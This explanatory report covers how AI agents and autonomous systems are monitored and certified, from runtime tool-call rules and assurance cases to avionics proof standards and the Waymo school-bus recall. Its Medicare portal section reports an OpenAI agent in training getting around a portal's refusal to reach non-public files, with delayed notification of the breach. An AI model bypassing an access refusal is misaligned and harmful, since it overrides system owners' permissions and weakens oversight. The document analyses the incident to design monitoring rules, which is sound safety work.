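For the robot, precision is the share of flagged tasks that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous tasks that the rules flagged. A recall of 70.96% means the rules missed more than a quarter of the dangerous tasks. The paper's abstract gives 95.56% as the precision and 70.96% as the recall, but a results table presents 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught. A regulator would need to know which is right, because the table's version makes the rules look much safer.

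### A blocked call and a lawful course of action

Even a perfect monitor guarantees only that the agent never makes a call that its rules forbid. The agent's actions may still be unlawful when taken together. For example, an agent that helps a company recruit staff may lawfully read applications, rank candidates and send rejections. But if it rejects people because of their age, the result may be illegal discrimination, even though no single email reveals it.

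An *AgentSpec* condition can check the earlier steps of a run, so a developer could write a rule that compares the agent's rejections. The rule would still miss a pattern spread over hundreds of separate runs unless the monitor kept records of them all. The monitor would also need a way to check whether an apparent pattern had a lawful explanation, such as a difference in qualifications.

The law can also require an action, and a rule that blocks tool calls cannot stop an agent from failing to act. If a company must answer a customer's complaint within 14 days, the monitor needs a clock and a record of the complaint. A check at the end of the task could catch a missing answer, but only if the agent finishes before the deadline.

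Blocking a call can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a patient's hospital appointment. It cancels the old one, and then a privacy rule stops it from sending the details needed to book the new one. The patient now has no appointment, even though every call that went through obeyed the rules. The developer could require the agent to secure the new appointment before cancelling the old one, much as online verification requires a car to keep a fail-safe plan.

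Kolt and colleagues distinguish between formal and probabilistic guarantees. A developer might offer a formal guarantee for a particular kind of tool call and a probabilistic one, based on tests on realistic tasks, for the agent's general behaviour. A certificate would have to state which claim each guarantee supports.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had been researching public medical spending. OpenAI said its models had taken unintended actions while looking for answers, and that it had found no evidence that they had accessed patient records.

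BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent gained access while OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and government spending. The portal denied the agent's request for information, but the agent got around the restriction and reached files that were not public. Australian officials described the portal's contents as aggregated statistics. The investigation was still under way in late September.

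A check on the task alone would have found nothing wrong, because researching public spending is lawful. The check had to examine the agent's actions. One possible rule is:

- Trigger: the agent is about to request a file from a website.
- Condition: the website has already refused the agent this information, and nobody entitled to do so has since given permission.
- Enforcement: stop and ask a person.

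To apply this rule, the monitor would have had to know several things:

- *What the refusal meant.* A website may reject a request because a page has moved or a server is overloaded, and trying again is then perfectly normal. The monitor has to distinguish a fault from a prohibition.
- *Whether the new request sought the same information.* A file may have a different name or address from the page that the website refused to show.
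- *Which files were public.* The portal held both public and non-public files, so a list of approved websites would not have been enough. A ban on government websites would have gone too far, because officials said that the agent's use of three others was authorised.
- *Who could give permission.* That was the agency running the portal, not OpenAI or a user who wanted the answer.

A cautious monitor could manage without some of this knowledge by treating every refusal as a prohibition until a person had reviewed it. This would interrupt many harmless tasks, but that would be acceptable when the agent is working on somebody else's system. The monitor would still have to recognise refusals, which is harder when they appear as error messages on ordinary pages, as they do on some websites.

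To stop the agent, the monitor would not have needed to determine whether the access was legal. That depends on which country's law applies and how it defines unauthorised access. A rule about respecting refusals may be simpler and stricter than the law, so a developer could adopt it everywhere.

BOL News reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August, but the Australian government says it received no notification until 10 September. The first notice went to a general email inbox. Checking tool calls would not have solved this reporting problem. A monitor can record an incident and alert the developer, but people have to inform those affected.

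A certificate that applied only to released products would also have missed this incident, because the agent was still in training. O'Keefe and colleagues list development as one of the stages at which the law could impose duties. Under such a duty, a developer would have to put the checks in place before giving an agent access to other people's systems, even if the agent were never released.

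## How evidence becomes approval

A regulator deciding whether an autonomous system may operate could receive a proof about its agent, trial results for its sensors, simulations and a record of past use. An *assurance case* connects this evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Regulators in defence, aviation and healthcare often rely on one before they approve a system.

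Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, say that industries adopted the method because of accidents and complexity. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. The car industry's standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, requires a safety case because cars now contain intricate electronics from long chains of suppliers.

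### An assurance case for an unmanned aircraft

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. The engineer writes down the main claim, divides it into subclaims and explains why the subclaims together support it. She keeps dividing until each subclaim rests on a piece of evidence, and records the assumptions.

Take an unmanned aircraft that follows the Rules of the Air and ranks emergency landing sites by the harm they might cause. The main claim could be: "This aircraft is acceptably safe and lawful for carrying parcels by day over farmland and small towns, without a pilot." A simple case for it might look like this:

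| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The formulas express the Rules of the Air correctly | Review by lawyers and pilots; cases with known answers | The reviewers considered every kind of encounter |
| The agent obeys the formulas | Model checking | The aircraft runs the program that the tool checked |
| The agent's beliefs are accurate enough | Sensor trials | The weather in the trials resembles the weather in service |
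| The ranking of harms is acceptable | Approval by an authority; checks of particular scenarios | The scenarios include the difficult ones |
| The agent picks the least harmful site it knows of | Model checking | The planner lists every serious harm at each site |
| The aircraft can reach the site it picks | Simulation and flight tests | The fault leaves the aircraft controllable |

No row is enough by itself. Excellent sensors, for example, don't help an agent that turns the wrong way.

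The assumption about the planner's list is the most likely to fail. After an engine failure, the aircraft may have a minute to check whether anybody is in a field, and a person under a tree is hard to see from the air. If the planner misses that person, the agent will follow its rules correctly and still choose the wrong field.

Testing this assumption with operating records would take decades. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 flights a year and one in 10,000 ends in an emergency landing, or ten a year. To be 95% confident that the planner overlooks people in fewer than one emergency in 100, the developer would need about 300 landings in a row without such a mistake, which would take 30 years. She would have to stage trials instead, flying over fields where volunteers are standing, sitting or lying down, and comparing the planner's list with the truth.

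The developer could also narrow the claim. If the aircraft flies only along routes with fenced landing sites surveyed in advance, the case depends much less on finding people from the air.

The word "acceptably" in the main claim also matters. According to Fisher and colleagues' work on self-certifying systems, a certificate means that the law can treat a system as "safe enough" and the risk of using it as acceptable. It doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

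### Requirements from the pilot's licence

An assurance case can contain good evidence for every subclaim and still leave out a subclaim that matters. If a system replaces a licensed person, Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for requirements in four places:

1. *What the licence tests.* Developers can test physical skills, such as the fine adjustments needed to land, in simulation. For knowledge, they can check that the software uses it, for example by planning around a runway that an official notice lists as closed. Developers can skip skills that the system will never use, so an autopilot that works only at cruising altitude doesn't have to know how to land.
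2. *What examiners take for granted.* A pilot feels an unusual vibration, and recognises some sounds as bad even if she has never heard them before.
3. *What the law requires, and when someone may depart from it.* Developers have to ask which situations justify breaking a rule, how the system will recognise them and how it will decide what to do. They also need to know which rules are absolute and which can give way.
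4. *What the controls assume about their user.* Designers build cockpits for human hands, reaction times and typical human mistakes. They also allow for the time a person needs to understand a situation before taking over. A developer can have the software work the existing controls, add a separate interface for it, or replace the controls.

For the parcel aircraft, the second place would add a subclaim missing from the table, that the aircraft detects damage for which it has no dedicated sensor. The third would require the regulator to put in writing which rules matter more than others, a judgment it could previously leave to the pilot.

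The method's obvious weakness is that software may handle every task in the examination and still fail at a slight variation. An examiner can watch a human candidate perform a few tasks and infer that she can manage similar ones, because people usually can. The list of requirements for software therefore has to be much longer than the licence syllabus, and nobody knows when it is complete. Fisher and colleagues call their process an outline that needs more work, especially for unusual situations that are hard to anticipate.

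### Where proof already earns credit

Aviation authorities already accept formal proof as evidence about some software. DO-178B, the previous standard for airborne software, relied on reviews, analyses and tests. Its successor, DO-178C, came with RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, which explains how a developer can use proof for some of the same purposes. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) says that proof is expected to be "at least as good as" a conventional approach.

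Developers who follow DO-178C work down through several levels:

1. system requirements, which say what the equipment must do;
2. high-level requirements for the software;
3. low-level requirements for its individual parts;
4. source code, which programmers write;
5. executable code, which runs on the aircraft.

At each level, they have to show that the result agrees with the level above.

Airbus uses proof to show that the source code meets the low-level requirements. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that proof replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Airbus calls the method *unit proof*, after the unit tests it replaces. An engineer first writes the requirements for a function, which is a small piece of the program, in logic. A programmer then writes the function in C, and a tool tries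 to prove that the function meets its requirements.

Suppose a function receives two altitude readings and must return the lower one. Its *precondition* limits the inputs, for instance to altitudes between 0 and 60,000 feet. Its *postcondition* requires the output to equal one of the readings and be no higher than either. A proof shows that the function meets the postcondition for every permitted pair of readings, whereas testing checks only some of those pairs.

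Testers normally measure how much of the program their tests have run, to find code they missed. This measure does not apply to a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four checks. Engineers must justify every assumption behind the proof, show that the requirements cover all inputs and outputs, look for unintended connections between data, and look for code that serves no requirement. Airbus also examines the compiler's output, because a compiler could introduce an error after the proof.

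Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that unit proof doesn't catch mismatches between what one function provides and what another requires. For example, one function might correctly return an altitude in feet, while the function that uses it correctly processes an altitude in metres. Airbus was developing a method to prove groups of functions together. Meanwhile, it wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tested the software against them.

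An ethical policy belongs at the top of this list, among the system requirements. Airbus proved that programmers had correctly implemented requirements near the bottom, which didn't involve deciding whether an aircraft should land on a road or in a field with people in it. Moy and Ledinot also note that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements. Formal methods could therefore miss a harm that nobody included in the ranking.

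The safety record of DO-178 has the same limit. When Moy and Ledinot wrote, nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since the 1992 version came into use. This record is impressive, but it would not include any deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a dangerous requirement.

A regulator also needs to trust the proof tool. Aviation has a procedure for this, called *tool qualification*, but developers had rarely put formal tools through it. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* describe a simulated qualification of Java PathFinder between 2014 and 2016. AJPF, the tool used for most of the proofs about ethical agents, extends Java PathFinder, so the exercise is useful preparation. However, a regulator would still have to consider the extension, and a simulated qualification gives no credit towards a real certificate.

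### What the standards certify

Several standards deal directly with ethics or autonomy. Fisher and colleagues describe the British standard and the three drafts from the engineering association IEEE, which has since published all three. UL 4600 comes from the American safety organisation UL.

| Standard | Subject | What a certificate could cover |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Identifying ethical harms from robots and reducing the risk | Nothing by itself, because it gives guidance |
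| IEEE 7000 | Addressing ethical concerns during design | A process |
| IEEE 7001 | Measurable levels of transparency | One property of a product |
| IEEE 7009 | Designing mechanisms that fail safely | Mainly a process, for one part of a product |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | A product's safety case |

None of the five standards gives a machine a ranking of harms to follow. A company could follow IEEE 7000 carefully and still produce the smart home that wouldn't evacuate its residents. A highly transparent aircraft could still land on people, although its transparency would help investigators explain why. UL 4600 comes closest to the assurance case for the parcel aircraft, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving or flying.

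These standards are still useful sources of evidence. A record of who raised which concern during design could support the subclaim that the ranking is acceptable. A transparency rating could support a claim that investigators can find out why the aircraft broke a rule.

### An argument about ethics as a whole

Porter and colleagues extend the assurance case from safety to ethics. They provide a template, which they call PRAISE, for arguing that a particular system is ethically acceptable in a particular place. It has four main goals:

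- *beneficence*: the system benefits the people it affects;
- *non-maleficence*: it does them no unjustified harm;
- *respect for human autonomy*: people can still live by their own reasons;
- *justice*: the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fall fairly on different groups.

Transparency supports all four, since nobody can assess the argument without knowing how the system and its developers work. Using the system is acceptable if no affected group could reasonably object.

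Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre. Suppose it would reduce total injuries from 100 to 60 a year but increase injuries to cyclists from 10 to 20. Anyone who looks only at the total would approve it. Under the template, the cyclists have a good objection, because they would bear more risk while others became safer. The company could respond by keeping its taxis off the main cycling routes, even if this made the service slower.

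This argument covers far more of what matters than the proofs about ethical agents do. Model checking can show that a taxi's agent avoids the most serious harm it has information about, which supports part of one goal in the argument. It can't show that the service should exist or that its risks are fairly shared.

The word "reasonably" is difficult to apply because somebody must decide which objections count. A taxi driver who loses her income has an objection, and so does a resident who dislikes the look of the cars. Porter and colleagues want affected people to help build and check each case, and they say the template supports human judgement and can't replace it. An approving body could use the template to find out what a developer has ignored, but not to calculate its decision.

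### Updates and systems that check themselves

A certificate describes a system at one moment. Approval usually rests on the assumptions that hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them in advance, and that they won't change. Fisher and colleagues doubt all three for complex autonomous systems. Parts wear out, surroundings change, and a system that learns may acquire behaviour that nobody assessed.

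Software updates alone can make a certificate obsolete. Kusnirakova and Buhnova examined standards for automated cars from 2016 to 2022 in *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*. Only seven of the standards they reviewed provided for updating a certified system without repeating the whole certification process.

A good assurance case makes updates easier because it shows what each piece of evidence supports. If the parcel aircraft gets a new camera, its developer has to repeat the sensor trials, but the proof about the agent's decisions still holds as long as the camera supplies the same kinds of belief. If a programmer changes one of the agent's plans, the sensor trials remain valid, but the developer has to rerun the model checker. Airbus found it cheaper to repeat proofs than tests. Retrained neural networks are harder to recheck because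 a small amount of new data can change their output in unrelated situations.

Some changes happen during operation, when nobody is there to repeat a test. In 2018 Fisher and colleagues proposed *self-certification* for these. The name suggests more than they intend. The system doesn't issue itself a new certificate. It checks whether it is still within the limits under which the regulator approved it. To do so, its agent uses four models:

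- a self model, describing its parts and what they can do;
- a safety model, containing the limits and assumptions from the original certification;
- a task model, listing what it has to do;
- an interaction model, setting out how it must communicate with people.

Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to the ground at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send_status

The requirement is that, at every moment, the aircraft will send its status within one second. In the self model, the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When sensors detect damage to the antenna, the agent records a belief that the antenna isn't working. A runtime monitor infers that the aircraft can't send and therefore can't meet the requirement, and it warns the agent. The agent may find another way to communicate. In the worst case, it makes an emergency landing.

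The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow from the self model. A broken antenna means the aircraft can't send *or* can't receive. Fisher and colleagues recognise this later, when they suggest the agent might discover that only receiving has failed. An aircraft that skipped this check might land in a field unnecessarily. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the agent separate beliefs about sending and receiving.

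If a sensor should report 20 times a second and reports only 10 times, the agent can easily tell that something is wrong. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect, because the agent needs some idea of what the data ought to look like.

Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the monitors by hand at first, because safety cases are long documents in ordinary language. The monitors are simpler than the whole system and so easier to verify, but they can check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. For the parcel aircraft, a monitor could compare the current weather with conditions in the sensor trials and send the aircraft home when fog comes in, but it couldn't detect that the planner had overlooked a person.

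### Finding violations after approval

Other people often notice a violation before the developer does or the system detects it. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates when it suspects a defect. In October 2025, it opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis after one drove around a school bus that had stopped for children. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, with a software update as the remedy. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, reported that violations continued after the update.

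If the agent believes that a school bus has stopped for children, the car must stop and stay there. This rule is simple enough for a model checker, but a car could still break it if it fails to detect the flashing lights, if the agent believes that the bus is letting it pass, or if its plan for getting round stationary vehicles takes over. Each cause needs a different correction, so an update that fixes one leaves the others.

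Showing that a correction works also takes a long time. If the cars had been breaking the rule once in every 1,000 encounters, the company would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. A week without violations after an update is therefore weak evidence that the fault is fixed. Replaying the recorded encounters in simulation is quicker, and a regulator could require it before a company reports that it has fixed the fault.

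Traffic tickets normally go to a driver, which has been a problem for police when a vehicle has none. Since July 2026, California law has allowed an officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic rule to issue a *notice of noncompliance* to its manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants permits for these vehicles, can use the notices to look for patterns.

A notice records what the car did but not why. To decide whether to correct the sensors, correct the plans or accept the violation, the department would also need the car's record of the information it acted on. Notices also depend on an officer being present, just as the Austin reports depended on cameras. A low count of notices may mean that the cars drive well or that few people are watching.

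### Who may approve an ethical policy

The developer knows the system best, but it shouldn't approve its own policy, because it gains from a permissive one and the people at risk on the ground are not its customers. Stakeholder sign-off doesn't solve this, because stakeholders can miss what a policy implies, as the smart home's developers did.

A regulator is more independent and can judge from the evidence whether a program follows a ranking and whether the scenarios test it properly. It has less authority to decide whose safety comes first. An aviation agency, for example, has a mandate to keep flights safe, but voters never asked it to weigh a risk to ten strangers against a town's electricity supply.

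A legislature has that authority, but it can't write the whole policy. Germany's parliament put human life first and prohibited weighting people by personal characteristics. It would be unreasonable to ask it to rank damage to power lines against damage to greenhouses for every type of drone.

Fisher and colleagues suggest distinguishing behaviour that people clearly consider ethical, behaviour they clearly consider unethical, and behaviour on which they disagree. A developer can propose a policy for the clear cases, and a regulator can approve it after checking what it implies. Where people disagree and strangers bear the risk, the legislature should set the priority, and the regulator should publish a detailed ranking based on it. Systems that cross borders would also need agreements between countries, whose requirements may contradict each other.

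Later changes to the ranking should also need the regulator's approval. Swapping two numbers in an ethical policy is a small software update, but it could send an aircraft towards people instead of a power line. A developer might reasonably be free to improve the aircraft's route planning without approval, but it should need permission to change which harm the aircraft avoids first.
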